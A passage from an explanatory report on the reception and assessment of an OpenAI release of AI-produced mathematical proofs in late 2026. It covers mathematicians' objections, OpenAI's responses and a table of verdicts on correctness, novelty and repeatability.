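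Much of the criticism concerned the effect on mathematics rather than the correctness of the results. In a September letter, twenty-eight Fields medallists had warned that using open problems to test models could close off lines of research without producing new techniques or understanding. More than 8,000 mathematicians had signed the letter by the October release. Two days after the release, the Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. It called the release a demonstration of power, according to the Indian Express article *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*.

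OpenAI responded to only some of these complaints. It argued that testing its internal models on mathematics helps it develop tools for scientists, which amounts to refusing the advisory group's first request. It said it would act on feedback and not seek academic credit for the models' discoveries. In October it described the committees as an experiment in turning raw results into scientific understanding, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI announces three ‘major’ scientific discoveries in math, computer science and physics*.

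The critics' complaints about secrecy are relevant to judging the model's ability. Mathematicians at a Royal Society meeting in London on 29 October warned that keeping details secret makes needless errors more likely and can create an illusion of progress, Hindustan Times reported. The critics' arguments about understanding don't count against the model's ability, because a proof can be correct even if nobody understands it.

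### Verdicts

These verdicts reflect the evidence available at the end of November 2026.

| Question | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Is it correct? | Lean proofs for about 42% of the 372 families by 10 October; three manuscripts withdrawn and 14 proofs repaired; long papers that few people have read closely | Yes for the zeta theorem and any other Lean proof whose statement experts have vetted; undecided for the rest |
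| Is it new? | Famous problems with long records of failed attempts; no public literature search for each result; incomplete citations | Yes for the best-known problems, if the proofs hold; unknown for many obscure ones |
| Is it beyond people? | No human baseline; results in many fields within weeks; some problems on which specialists had worked for decades | Beyond what anyone had achieved, and far faster and broader than any individual; not shown to be beyond what people could achieve |
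| Did the model do it alone? | OpenAI's account of one prompt and one agent; prompts for ten families; at least two exceptions; staff chose what to publish | Plausible for most results, but unverified |
| Would it happen again? | Results on 9.3% of about 4,000 problems and claimed full solutions to 5.9%; unknown selection and number of attempts; no outside access | Success on many different problems is well supported; repeatability on any one problem is unknown |
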